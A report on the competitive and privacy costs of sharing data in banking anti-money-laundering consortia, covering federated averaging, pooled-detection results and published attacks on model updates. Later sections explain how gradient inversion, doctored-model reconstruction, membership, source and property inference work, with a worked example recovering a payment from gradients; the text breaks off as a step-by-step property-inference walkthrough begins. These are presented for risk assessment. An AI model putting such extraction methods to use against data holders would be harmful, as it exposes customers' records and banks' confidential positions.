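# Information leakage and the competitive cost of sharing data in machine learning consortia

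## What the members of a consortium share, and who can see it

Banks and payment firms that face the same criminals sometimes work together to detect fraud and money laundering. A consortium is a group of separate institutions, often competitors, that jointly train a machine learning model or exchange warnings about risky accounts. The information a member shares to help the others catch criminals can also reveal details about its customers, losses and detection methods, so a member that expects to lose business as a result has a reason to share less.

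The case for joining starts with the fact that launderers move money through several banks. Suppose a gang tricks a pensioner into paying €60,000 into an account at Bank A. Within the hour, the account holder sends the money to an account at Bank B, whose holder sends it to a small company's account at Bank C, and the company wires it abroad. Bank A has records of the pensioner's payment and the transfer to Bank B. Bank B has records of the transfers from Bank A and to Bank C. Bank C has records of a payment from Bank B and a wire to a foreign supplier, which look like the transactions of an honest importer. Of the four payments, no bank has a record of more than two.

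Both banks at the ends of a transfer record its amount, time, currency and direction, so each lacks only the rest of the other account's activity. Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in synthetic payment data in *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*. With the banks divided into four groups, a group that had dealt with an outside account could see about 37% of that account's transactions. With 32 groups, the share fell to about 25%. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, complained of the same "information silos" in March 2023, according to Rahmat Lim's *Bill introduced to establish platform for financial institutions to share information*, a law firm's note.

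In simulations, the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub found that joint analysis was better at detecting laundering networks than banks working alone. Five of Singapore's banks now pool transaction data to identify scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). A consortium that would rather not move transaction records can share something narrower, either model updates or flags.

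### One round of joint training

In federated learning, each member trains a shared model on its own data and sends out only the result. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and federated averaging, the method that most later work starts from.

1. A coordinator, the party that combines the members' contributions, sends every member the current model. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters.
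2. Each member trains the model on its own records, which shifts the numbers.
3. Each member sends its shifted numbers back. This is the model update.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, giving more weight to members with more data, and the average is the model for the next round.

In symbols, with K members, of which member k holds n_k of the n records in total:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

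Here w with the superscript k is what member k sends back after training in round t, and w without the superscript is the new shared model.

For example, one parameter in the model is the weight on money leaving an account within an hour of arriving. All three banks start the round with this weight at 1.0.

| Bank | Records | Share of all records | Parameter after local training | Share × parameter |
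|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 million | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 3 million | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 million | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Shared model | 10 million | 1.0 | | 1.27 |

Bank C is the smallest of the three banks, but it contributed 0.20 of the 0.27 increase in the shared parameter. Perhaps its investigators had just confirmed a series of mule accounts, which launderers borrow or buy to pass money through. Banks A and B now get a model that treats rapid pass-through as more suspicious, without having seen any of Bank C's records.

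Every round begins with the coordinator sending everyone the same model, because averaging parameters works better when the networks start from the same values. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small networks for reading handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average of the two did better on the full set of images than either network alone if they had started from the same random values, but it was a bad model if they had started from different ones.

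A member may send the change in its parameters instead of the parameters themselves. This hides nothing from the coordinator, which knows the parameters at the start of the round and can add the change to them. The rounds repeat until the model converges or the members reach a set limit. Losavio and colleagues ran 100 rounds in their experiments, and a bank in such a scheme sends 100 updates, each computed from its own customers' records.

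### Flags

A flag is a warning or risk score that a member attaches to a particular account, customer or payment. The clearest working example is COSMIC, a platform that MAS runs for banks in Singapore. Global Compliance News' *Singapore MAS proposes information sharing platform to prevent money laundering terrorism financing* (2021) describes the original plan, which had three kinds of message. With a Request, one bank asks another about a customer. If the customer's behaviour crosses a higher threshold, the bank must send a Provide message, without being asked, to other institutions linked to the customer's activities, and they must also assess the customer. A bank issues an Alert after it has reported the customer to the authorities and decided to end the relationship. The Alert adds the customer's name to a watch list, and every participant must check its existing and prospective customers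 against that list.

COSMIC opened in April 2024 with DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered. Sharing was voluntary at first (MAS, 2024) and covered only certain risks in commercial banking, including the misuse of companies and trade finance.

Flags can also come from a central operator. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* describes Project Hertha, in which the operator of a simulated payment system looked for suspicious patterns across all the banks it served and sent each bank risk indicators on particular accounts. The banks still did the investigating and reporting.

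In the €60,000 case, model updates would, over several rounds, make all three banks quicker to suspect accounts that empty within the hour, but Bank C would never learn from them that the money in this company's account came from a pensioner two banks back. Bank C could learn that from a flag, if Bank A sent it in time, but only because the flag would point to an identifiable customer. Some messages fall between model updates and flags. Losavio and colleagues also tested a scheme in which a bank discloses only an account's total counts of incoming and outgoing payments. These counts are hardly an accusation, but they concern one identifiable account, so they belong with the flags when considering who learns what.

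### Who sees what

The coordinator sees the most. Unless the members use cryptography to prevent it, the coordinator receives each update separately and knows who sent it. In the example, it would know that the figure 2.0 came from Bank C. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes an "honest-but-curious" coordinator, who follows the rules but reads everything, from a malicious one, who also tampers with the training. The choice of coordinator therefore matters a good deal. *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggests an industry association. On COSMIC the regulator runs the platform, which may ease a bank's fear of its rivals but make it worry about what the regulator can see.

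McMahan and colleagues point out that an update cannot contain more information than the records behind it and usually contains much less, but it can still reveal a lot. In their example, a simple text model has one parameter for each word, and the parameters that change reveal exactly which words the user has typed. Similarly, if a bank trained a model with one parameter for each destination country, a rival who read the update could list the countries to which the bank's customers send money. Such inferences are harder with larger models, but attacks on updates exist.

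Other members see the shared model after every round, and they know what they contributed. If Bank A knows the sizes of the other two, it can remove its own 0.60 from the combined 1.27 and work out that Banks B and C together averaged 1.34. It cannot tell from this one figure which of them has the mule accounts. In a consortium of two, the same calculation gives the other bank's update exactly. Whoever receives a flag learns, without any calculation, that the sender deals with this customer and finds the customer suspicious. A bank that collects enough flags from one sender can roughly estimate how suspicious a customer must seem before that sender flags them.

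A criminal receives none of the consortium's messages but can watch what the banks do. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) simulated a launderer who sees which accounts the authorities freeze and takes the lowest risk score among them as the threshold. Against a fixed threshold, the launderer split payments by a factor of 2.3 and cut their frequency to 65% of its earlier level. Detection got worse, with an AUPRC (a measure of detection quality suited to rare events) of 0.401 on the last day of the test, compared with 0.469 when the launderer did not adapt. A real launderer would have less information, since the scores of frozen accounts are hidden and have to be guessed from the payments. MAS does not want banks to tell customers that they are on the COSMIC list because criminals would then cover their tracks, a spokesperson explained in The Straits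 Times' *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*. A consortium may make the problem worse, because if all its members use the same model and threshold, a launderer who works out one bank's limits also knows the limits at every other member.

### Why a few banks are not a million phones

McMahan and colleagues designed federated averaging for mobile phones, where most of this matters less. Avent and colleagues report that a round typically involves between 50 and 5,000 phones, from a population that may run to billions, and that a given phone will probably take part only once. Among organisations, there are usually between 2 and 100 participants, and Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, expect each of them to stay throughout training. If 5,000 phones with equal amounts of data take part in a round, each supplies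 0.02% of the average, whereas Bank C supplies 20% in every round.

Companies in a consortium also want different things from phone users. Huang and colleagues give the example of next-word prediction on phones, where Google runs the training automatically inside the app and the user has little to negotiate. Companies have long-term plans and lawyers, and can bargain over the terms or walk away. Chen and colleagues note that the companies also end up owning the model, whereas a model trained on phones belongs to the coordinator. According to Avent and colleagues, when only the participants receive the final model, the concern about secrecy shifts from outsiders toward the other participants.

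How useful a bank's update is to another member depends on whether the two compete. Chen and colleagues observe that banks in different regions have different customers, while banks in the same region may compete for the same ones. An update that is harmless for a distant bank to see could therefore be worth money to a local one.

### Three costs of cooperating with rivals

A bank that joins a consortium can lose money in three ways. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others, yet discussions often conflate them.

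Leakage cost is the profit a member loses because of what others infer about it. Suppose Bank A's analysts notice, over several rounds, that one of the other banks has a growing problem with mule accounts among new business customers. They guess it is Bank C, which has been advertising ten-minute account opening, and Bank A's sales staff start mentioning it to Bank C's better clients. Ni and colleagues tie this cost to mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If Bank C sent back the same number every round whatever its records contained, the mutual information between its updates and its records would be zero, but the updates would be useless. In their model, the cost rises as the updates depend more closely on the records, because a reader can then work out more from them.

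Rival-strengthening cost is the profit a member loses because the shared model makes its competitors better, even if nothing leaks. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, give the example of a city where a few taxi firms each use their own trip data to schedule drivers. If they train together, every firm's scheduling improves, and the firm that used to be best at it may lose its advantage. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, represent the same effect through market shares. In their setup, customers tend to choose the firm with the more accurate model, so a rival's improvement takes customers away. Encrypting every update perfectly would not reduce this cost. Its size in banking is less clear. Customers notice a late taxi or a bad hotel recommendation, but few choose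 a bank for its fraud model, even if they do notice when it blocks their card.

Customer-friction cost is the business a member loses because stricter detection delays or wrongly blocks its customers. Bank C holds up a builder's payroll for two days over a false alarm, and the builder moves to a bank that asks fewer questions. Ni and colleagues treat this as distinct from the problems of sharing information, since a bank bears it even when it reports truthfully, while its rivals enjoy the safer system for free. (The expense of investigating suspicious payments is a further item in their accounts.)

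It is unclear whether a consortium increases or reduces the friction caused by false alarms. In an illustration that Ni and colleagues ran on synthetic data, 2.8% of innocent transactions set off an alarm when banks worked alone, compared with 5.7% when they trained together and reported truthfully. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025), a companion study of the detection system, reports fewer false alarms from joint training. The effect must depend partly on where the banks set the threshold, because any detector catches more criminals if its users accept more false alarms.

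Harm to customers' privacy is separate from all three, because the customers bear it rather than the bank. A mistaken entry on a watch list could shut an honest importer out of six banks at once. The importer would not know why, since the banks do not tell customers that they are on the list, and the bank that made the mistake might lose nothing. Conversely, if rivals learn that Bank C's fraud losses doubled in March, Bank C may suffer even though the rivals have learned nothing about any individual account holder. So a technique that hides every customer can still reveal the bank's own position.

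## What pooling adds to detection, and for whom

A bank will accept some of these drawbacks if the consortium helps it detect enough money laundering. This benefit is hard to measure because laundering is rare and no bank knows how much of it goes unnoticed. The most detailed figures come from synthetic payments, which a program generates and labels as laundering or legitimate.

### Why accuracy misleads

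In the synthetic data behind most of these figures, banks in the United States handle 855,006 payments, of which 3,043 are illicit, so a detector that cleared every payment would be 99.6% accurate.

*Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* compares two ways of training the same model on such data. Ordinary training treats all mistakes alike. The alternative, focal loss, gives more weight to the cases the model finds hard, which tend to be the rare illicit ones. The error rates for the United States, applied to all 855,006 payments, work out as follows:

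| Detector | Illicit payments missed | Innocent payments flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears everything | 3,043 | 0 | 99.6% |
| Ordinary training | 1,518 | 3,578 | 99.4% |
| Focal loss | 201 | 44,643 | 94.8% |

The detector that flags nothing has the highest accuracy of the three. The missed-case rate, the share of illicit payments that a detector clears, reverses the ranking, at 100%, 50% and 7%. But this rate doesn't count the 44,643 innocent payments that were flagged and that someone has to review. With focal loss, only about 6% of the alerts would be right.

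Both kinds of error depend on where the bank sets its threshold for an alert, and AUPRC takes that choice out of the comparison. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, and recall is the share of illicit payments that the detector catches, or one minus the missed-case rate. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. The two trace a curve, and AUPRC is the area under it:

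$$\text{AUPRC} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

Here p(r) is the precision at recall r. Suppose a model ranks ten payments from most to least suspicious, and the two illicit ones come first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 when the bank reaches the first illicit payment and 2/4 when it reaches the second. Averaging these, the usual way to estimate the area, gives 0.75. If joint training moved the fourth payment up to second place, the score would be 1. A random ranking scores roughly the share of payments that are illicit, which is about 0.004 in the data, so a score of 0.4 is about 100 times better than chance.

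If a consortium's missed-case rate falls but its AUPRC does not change, the members may just be raising more alerts, which each could have done alone.

### The same model, alone and together

The payments come from a public benchmark that IBM researchers built. Their program simulates customers and accounts, has the customers pay salaries and bills at realistic rates, and then adds scripted laundering schemes. The researchers therefore know who all the launderers are, which no bank does. However, the simulated launderers use only the schemes in the scripts.

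*Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* mostly uses a subset of 1.4 million payments over ten days in September 2022. It splits them by the bank's nationality into seven members, six of them single countries and the seventh the rest of the world. A payment between two members appears in the records of both. The seven sets of records add up to 2.07 million, so nearly half of the payments must have crossed a border. That share is surely far higher than an ordinary retail bank sees, and it favours cooperation.

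The study's cleanest test of pooling uses a plain three-layer neural network that ignores links between accounts. The figures are averages over the seven markets.

| Training | AUPRC | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Each market alone | 0.403 | 20.0% |
| Federated learning | 0.433 | 7.1% |
| All records in one place | 0.448 | 6.2% |

Federated learning achieved two-thirds of the AUPRC gain and more than nine-tenths of the reduction in missed cases that came from pooling the records. False alarms also fell, so a lower threshold cannot fully explain the drop in missed cases.

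The choice of model mattered at least as much as the pooling. A random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, reached an AUPRC of 0.652 when each market trained its own, compared with 0.612 for the study's full system, which combines federated learning with a network that models the flow of money between accounts. The researchers prefer their own system because it missed only 5.5% of the laundering, while the random forests missed more than half. That is a weak reason, because a bank can lower a random forest's threshold to catch more cases. When the researchers trained one random forest on all the markets' records, its AUPRC fell to 0.622, although it missed fewer cases. A bank with a good model of its own might reasonably doubt that it would benefit from joining.

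The researchers also gave each market only 5% of its data to learn from, which left about 38 illicit payments for Spain and about 150 for the United States. With so few examples, almost any outside information is useful. A bank with years of closed investigations on file would probably gain less from pooling.

Detection improved when members exchanged updates less often than after every pass through the data. The researchers fixed total training at 4,000 passes and varied how often the members exchanged updates. The full system missed 20.7% of cases with an exchange after every pass and 4.3% with one after every fourth pass, while AUPRC rose from 0.585 to 0.610. With an exchange after every eighth pass, AUPRC rose again to 0.618 and the system missed 5.4% of cases. That schedule needs 500 exchanges instead of 4,000, which leaves far fewer updates for anyone to study.

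Laundering is still unrealistically common in this subset. On the full benchmark of more than 5 million payments, where about 0.08% are illicit, the system's AUPRC dropped to 0.328. It missed 23% of the illicit payments and flagged 6.8% of the innocent ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct.

### Which members gain

Ni and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the same benchmark, with a model that does use the links between accounts. They trained and tuned it on the first eight days and tested it on the last two. The table compares their results by market with those for the plain network. Each change is the result from federated learning minus the result from training alone, in percentage points.

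| Market | Payments | AUPRC, Ni and colleagues | Missed cases, Ni and colleagues | AUPRC, *Networked Markets* | Missed cases, *Networked Markets* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 855,006 | −1.40 | −4.85 | +1.24 | −10.26 |
| Germany | 275,129 | −0.91 | −7.90 | −1.24 | −12.94 |
| France | 244,589 | +1.61 | −14.43 | +5.69 | −20.50 |
| Spain | 207,098 | +7.65 | −12.27 | +0.28 | −12.76 |
| Italy | 194,155 | +2.60 | −13.09 | +1.88 | −18.00 |
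| China | 181,341 | −6.09 | −14.10 | +6.16 | −16.18 |
| Other countries | 111,847 | +1.54 | −2.15 | +6.84 | +0.42 |
| Average | | +0.71 | −9.83 | +2.98 | −12.89 |

Missed cases fell almost everywhere, but the changes in AUPRC were much less consistent. China's AUPRC fell six points in one study and rose six in the other. The studies used different models and test periods, but a Chinese bank cannot decide whether to join based on a result that changes sign this easily.

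Ni and colleagues also give a larger overall gain. In their main comparison, AUPRC rises from 0.432 to 0.471, or 3.9 points, compared with 0.71 points in the table. The table's figure is an unweighted average, so Spain counts as much as the United States. Weighting the markets by their payments widens the gap, because it shrinks the table's gain to about 0.05 points. The two figures also cannot come from the same run with the same thresholds. False alarms rise by 2.9 points in the main comparison but by at most 2.08 in any single market, and an average cannot exceed its largest value. The safest reading is that joint training improved the ranking of payments by between almost nothing and four points. It cut missed cases by 10 to 12 points, partly by raising more alerts.

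Those extra alerts were less accurate for some members than for others. If the error rates held across each market's full data, France would get about 24 more false alarms for every additional illicit payment it caught, the United States about 40, and the "other countries" group nearly 100.

Ni and colleagues conclude that members with little data benefit most. Their AUPRC figures fit this loosely, since both of the largest markets lose a little, but China is the second smallest and loses the most. In the plain-network experiment, how badly each market did alone is a better guide to how much it gained. France and Italy missed 25% and 28% of cases on their own and improved most. The United States missed 16% and improved less. The "other countries" group, the smallest of the seven, missed only 9% and gained nothing. This is partly because a member that misses few cases has few left to catch.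 It is still a problem for anyone recruiting members, because the bank with the best detector has the least to gain and the methods most worth hiding.

The United States holds 41% of the records in these experiments, so it weighs heavily in every average, and the other members can make out its contribution more easily than anyone else's. In return it gets a modest improvement at best. Even when *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* pooled all the records in one place, the United States was the only market where the plain network's AUPRC fell, from 0.501 to 0.474.

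What a member adds for the others is a separate matter. Ni and colleagues calculate it with the Shapley value, which averages what a member contributes over every order in which the members could have joined. They assume that the consortium's value is a sum over pairs of banks whose customers pay each other. Detection on the payments between two banks improves when one of them joins and improves again when the other does. Either is equally likely to have come first, so each gets credit for half of the total improvement:

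$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,C_{ij}\,\left(p_{ij}^{H} - p_{ij}^{0}\right)$$

Here w is the volume of dealings between banks i and j, and C is the loss the banks prevent by stopping an illicit payment between them. The two p terms are the chances of detection when both banks belong to the consortium and when neither does. The formula does not include payments between a bank's own customers. A large bank whose customers mostly pay each other may therefore be worth less to the consortium than a mid-sized bank that exchanges many payments with other banks.

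The simulations give this some support. When Ni and colleagues removed one market at a time, the consortium's AUPRC fell most without China, by 1.25 points. Removing the United States raised it by 1.32 points but also slightly increased missed cases. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* reports the same pattern with its full system, where removing the United States raised AUPRC from 0.610 to 0.623 and missed cases from 4.3% to 5.5%.

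In Ni and colleagues' results, China contributes the most to everyone's AUPRC, but its own AUPRC falls the most. The China figures are so unsteady that this may be chance. But federated averaging does nothing to prevent it, since every member gets the same model. A bank in that position would want some compensation before it sent anything.

The members in all of these experiments are whole countries, so each already combines banks that would be rivals in real life. The results measure what American banks as a group gain from German ones, and provide little evidence about what two local competitors would gain from each other.

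### A trial on real payments

The BIS Innovation Hub's evidence for joint analysis also came from simulations, but Singapore is testing it on real data. MAS announced a trial of early scam detection on 4 May 2026, with the police and the government's technology agency as partners, according to The Star's *Singapore's regulator works with banks, agencies to use AI* (2026). Five banks supply the data. FX News Group's *MAS partners with banking sector on POV harnessing AI* explains that the models train on the banks' past transactions, including account numbers. The banks therefore share much more than they would in a federated scheme, because the records themselves leave the bank.

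In November, Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and chair of MAS, said the trial was under way and that its aim was to find patterns no single bank can see (Chiang, 2026, *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*). The article contains no figures on scams caught or customers wrongly stopped. In early 2027, MAS will begin a design study of how a permanent system would operate and who would govern it.

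## What rivals can learn from model updates

Unlike the banks in Singapore's trial, members of a federated scheme don't share their records, but under some conditions someone with access to a model update can reconstruct the exact payments used to compute it. Even when that fails, updates can reveal facts about the bank as a whole, such as its share of fraudulent payments. A competitor would probably value these facts more than details of individual payments.

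### Recovering a payment by division

Training measures a model's loss, which is how wrong the model is on some records, and then shifts each parameter to reduce it. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises.

The simplest fraud model multiplies each feature of a payment by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and turns the total into a probability of laundering, p. The label y is 1 if investigators have confirmed the payment as laundering and 0 otherwise. With the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, a single record x produces these gradients:

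$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p-y)\,x \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p-y$$

The term p − y is the model's error on the record. The weight gradient is this error times the input, and the bias gradient is the error alone, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input.

Suppose Bank C trains on one record, the company's wire abroad in the €60,000 case. The record's three features are the amount in thousands of euros, the minutes since the money arrived and the age of the account in months. The current model gives the payment a 20% chance of being laundering, but investigators have confirmed that it was, so its label is 1 and the error is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

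| | Amount | Minutes since arrival | Account age | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 58 | 45 | 2 | |
| Gradient | −46.4 | −36.0 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Weight gradient ÷ bias gradient | 58 | 45 | 2 | |

Anyone who receives the four gradients can recover the payment exactly. They also learn that Bank C had marked it as laundering, because p − y is negative only when y is 1. Sending the changed parameters instead of the gradients would not help Bank C, because the size of the training step multiplies every entry equally and cancels in the division.

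Banks rarely train on one record at a time, and averaging over a batch mixes the records. With several records, the division returns a weighted sum in which each record counts in proportion to its error:

$$\sum_{j} \alpha_j x_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{p_j-y_j}{\sum_k (p_k-y_k)}$$

The update might also include a builder's payroll payment of €12,000, sent from a 50-month-old account 600 minutes after the money arrived. The payment is innocent, but the model gives it a 30% chance of being laundering, so its error is 0.3. The two records now have weights of 1.6 and −0.6, and the division returns an implausible payment of €85,600, made 288 minutes before the money arrived. If both records are innocent, however, their errors have the same sign and the result can look ordinary. For example, an innocent €4,000 payment made after 200 minutes from a 90-month-old account might have an error of 0.1.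 Mixing it with the payroll payment gives €10,000 after 500 minutes from a 60-month-old account, a payment that no customer made.

A neural network gives an attacker more chances because its first layer may contain a thousand of these weighted sums, called neurons. In the common ReLU design, a neuron outputs zero whenever its sum is negative, and a record that produces a zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch makes a neuron's sum positive, the division for that neuron returns the record exactly. The error term is more complicated than p − y, but it still cancels because it appears in both gradients.

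### Reconstruction attacks since 2019

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, credit Zhu and two co-authors with introducing the general attack, called gradient inversion, in 2019. It needs no isolated record. The attacker starts from a random guess, computes the gradient that the guess would have produced, and adjusts the guess until this gradient matches the one the member sent:

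$$\min_{x,\,y}\; d\big(\nabla L(x,y),\; \nabla L(x^{*},y^{*})\big)$$

Here x\* and y\* are the member's real record and label, and d measures the distance between the two gradients. Later versions add knowledge of what the data should look like, for instance that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours.

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the attacks published since then. Gradient matching was the most practical because it needs only an honest-but-curious coordinator, but its results were poor. The upper bound on its reconstruction error grew with the square root of the batch size. A well-trained model also leaked less than a new one, because different records produce similar gradients once the model is good, so the early rounds expose the most. Attacks that use a second model to generate plausible records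 depend on conditions that an attacker often cannot meet. In the most accurate attacks, the coordinator tampered with the model, which members can detect.

Someone who reconstructs a photograph can see whether it shows a face, but can't check a reconstructed payment record just by looking at it, as the €10,000 payment above illustrates. This had encouraged the belief that tables of numbers were safer than images. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), published in April, describes an attack that tests its own results.

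The attacker is the coordinator, which sends Bank C a doctored model in which every first-layer neuron has the same weights but a different bias. The neurons therefore compute the same score for a payment but switch on at different thresholds. If one neuron has a threshold of 10 and another has a threshold of 11, the coordinator can rescale their gradients and subtract the second from the first. This cancels out every payment that scores above 11 and leaves only those between 10 and 11. If only one payment is left, the coordinator can recover it by dividing the difference in the weight gradients by the difference in the bias gradients. In the next round, the coordinator ignores the empty ranges and divides the others more finely.

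The coordinator checks that a slice holds only one payment by cutting it into thinner slices and changing the model's last layer between rounds, which changes the error on every record. It then compares the original slice's old gradient with the gradients of the thinner slices. If each thinner slice holds at most one payment, some combination of their gradients reproduces the old one. If two payments still share a thinner slice, no combination does, because their errors have changed by different factors. Diana and colleagues prove that this test is almost never wrong under some technical conditions, one of which is that no record in the slice is a weighted sum of the others.

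In one test, the member had 2,048 Californian census records and a three-layer network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer. The new attack recovered all 2,048 records in 11 rounds and certified them in the twelfth, with no false ones. An earlier attack took 20 rounds even with ideal settings. After four rounds, the earlier attack had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart. The new attack also recovered complete sets of house sales and small images, but rounding errors prevented it from fully recovering a set of smartphone motion records.

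The coordinator in these tests needed to know the range of each feature but did not need a sample of similar data. It also had to see each member's update separately, and the members had to accept the doctored model without checking it. Each member computed a single gradient over all its records, whereas in federated averaging members take many training steps before they report. Diana and colleagues also tested federated averaging, with 1,024 census records and 30 rounds of attack. The table gives the share of records recovered.

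| Passes through the data per round | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 41% | 63% | 84% |
| 3 | 32% | 51% | 74% |
| 5 | 25% | 39% | 53% |

More local training protected the member, but larger batches mostly helped the attacker. Guo and colleagues recommend larger batches as a defence, and they do work against gradient matching. In this attack, though, a larger batch means fewer training steps per pass, so the model stays closer to the one the coordinator doctored. The certificate also became unreliable, as 3% to 20% of the records the attack returned were false.

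### How much of this applies to banks

Valadi and colleagues reach a far more reassuring conclusion. They assumed an honest-but-curious coordinator but otherwise gave it every advantage, with one image per batch, one training step, and the correct label. The coordinator could reconstruct a partly recognisable picture from only one of five modern image classifiers in their standard form, and adding a second image to the batch reduced even that to noise. The attack failed completely on three object-detection models trained in the normal way.

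The two studies are compatible because they test different attackers on different data. Valadi and colleagues tried only one target image in each setting and excluded attackers who have learned in advance what the data looks like. They leave open whether their results apply to other kinds of data, and they warn that small networks working on low-resolution images resemble the designs they found vulnerable. Fraud models trained on tables of payments may be closer to these small networks than to a large image classifier. The plain network in *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* has three layers, like the one Diana and colleagues attacked.

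In the April attack, a coordinator willing to tamper with the model could read some of a bank's raw payments, but no more than 999 per round, because a thousand neurons make at most 999 slices. Over 100 rounds, the number in Losavio and colleagues' experiments, that is at most 5% of Bank C's 2 million records. The tampering should also be easy to spot. A thousand identical rows of weights in the first layer would stand out, and the altered model would presumably do badly if the bank tested it on its own confirmed cases. Guo and colleagues recommend that members check every model they receive, which requires work from the bank's staff every round.

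A coordinator that follows the rules seems unlikely to recover payments, though the evidence is thinner than the image results suggest. According to Diana and colleagues, an earlier attack on tabular data returned noisy records with missing features, and attacks that recover records exactly worked only if the batch had fewer records than each record had features. If each payment has 30 features, the batch can contain at most 29 payments. A bank that trains on thousands of payments at a time far exceeds that limit. Another member would find recovery even harder because it receives only the combined model, which also reflects everyone else's records.

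### Testing for a known record or customer

An attacker who cannot reconstruct a record may still be able to test whether a member trained on it, which is called membership inference. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, ran such an attack on consortia of four members. The attacker can observe how the model responds to the record, or it can push the model to do worse on that record. If a member has the record, its next round of training sharply reduces the model's error on it. A coordinator can also cut one member off from the combined model, so that the model this member trains reflects its own data more strongly.

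The table gives the share of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

| Data | Other member, watching | Other member, interfering | Coordinator, watching | Coordinator, interfering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 65% | 68% | 71% | 82% |
| Hospital discharges | 62% | 66% | 65% | 71% |

Some models make the test much easier. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, attacked a model with separate parameters for each place in New York that users had visited. Training on a batch changed only the parameters for the places in it, the same leak that McMahan and colleagues described for words. With 100 records in a batch, 99% of the matches the attacker reported were correct. With 2,000, many more places appeared in each batch and the figure fell to 62%.

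Membership inference is a privacy problem for customers, but it seems less useful to a rival bank. The rival must already have a record to test whether it was in the training data, and when a payment goes from one bank to another, both banks already have a record of it.

A rival would gain more from knowing which bank serves a particular company. *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Li, Arazzi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a coordinator can find out which of ten members trained on data about a given person or device. Before the consortium starts, the coordinator trains some models with data about the target and some without, and learns to tell them apart by their internal outputs. It then applies the same test to the model each member sends back in the first round. Later rounds are less useful because averaging has spread the target's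 influence to every member's model. In the best case, the attack was right 88% of the time on average over 50 targets.

The coordinator must already have some data about the target. An industry association probably wouldn't have any, but a technology company that works for several banks might, and it could also have a reason to want the answer.

### Reading the fraud rate

A bank's rivals would gain little from one builder's payroll compared with learning that Bank C's fraud rate has doubled, that a fifth of its customers are restaurants, or that it has started to serve cryptocurrency exchanges. Property inference attacks recover such facts. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) defines their target as a global property of the training data that the owner did not intend to share. It suggests that these attacks may expose more in federated learning when a participant's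 data concerns only one or a few people, such as health readings on a phone. Whether the data concerns so few people is the right test for personal privacy, but a bank has the opposite concern, because a figure about two million customers can be a trade secret even if it identifies none of them.

In the simple model above, the fraud rate is close to the surface. When a bank averages the bias gradient over its records, the result is the model's average prediction minus the share of payments that are illicit:

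$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \bar{p}-\bar{y}$$

Suppose all the weights start at zero, so the model gives every payment a 0.5 probability of being illicit. If Bank C computes one gradient over all its records and sends a bias gradient of 0.496, then 0.4% of its payments are illicit. In later rounds, the coordinator has to estimate the average prediction, which it can do by running the model on similar payments. The difference then shows whether Bank C has more fraud than the shared model predicts for customers like its own. The estimate is less precise if Bank C takes several training steps per round.

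Published attacks on larger networks infer the label distribution, the share of records in each class. The attacks in *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) require the gradient of the last layer, the previous round's model and the number of records the member trained on. A coordinator in federated averaging has or can compute all three. *Fed-Listing* (2026) describes an attack on networks that model links, which a bank might use to follow money between accounts. The coordinator splits up a similar dataset, simulates a consortium on the pieces, and learns from the simulation how last-layer gradients depend on the mix of labels.

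Recasens and colleagues use these attacks to detect free-riders, members that send made-up updates to get the shared model without contributing. Updates from real training imply a plausible mix of labels from round to round, so the coordinator can infer each member's mix and look for implausible ones. This check also gives the coordinator an estimate of every member's fraud rate.

### Property inference, step by step

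A bank's customer mix and its move into a new line of business don't appear in any single gradient, so the attacker has to learn what they look like. Suppose Bank A and Bank C are the only members, and Bank A wants to know whether Bank C has started to serve cryptocurrency exchanges. Bank A could use the method of Melis and colleagues as follows.

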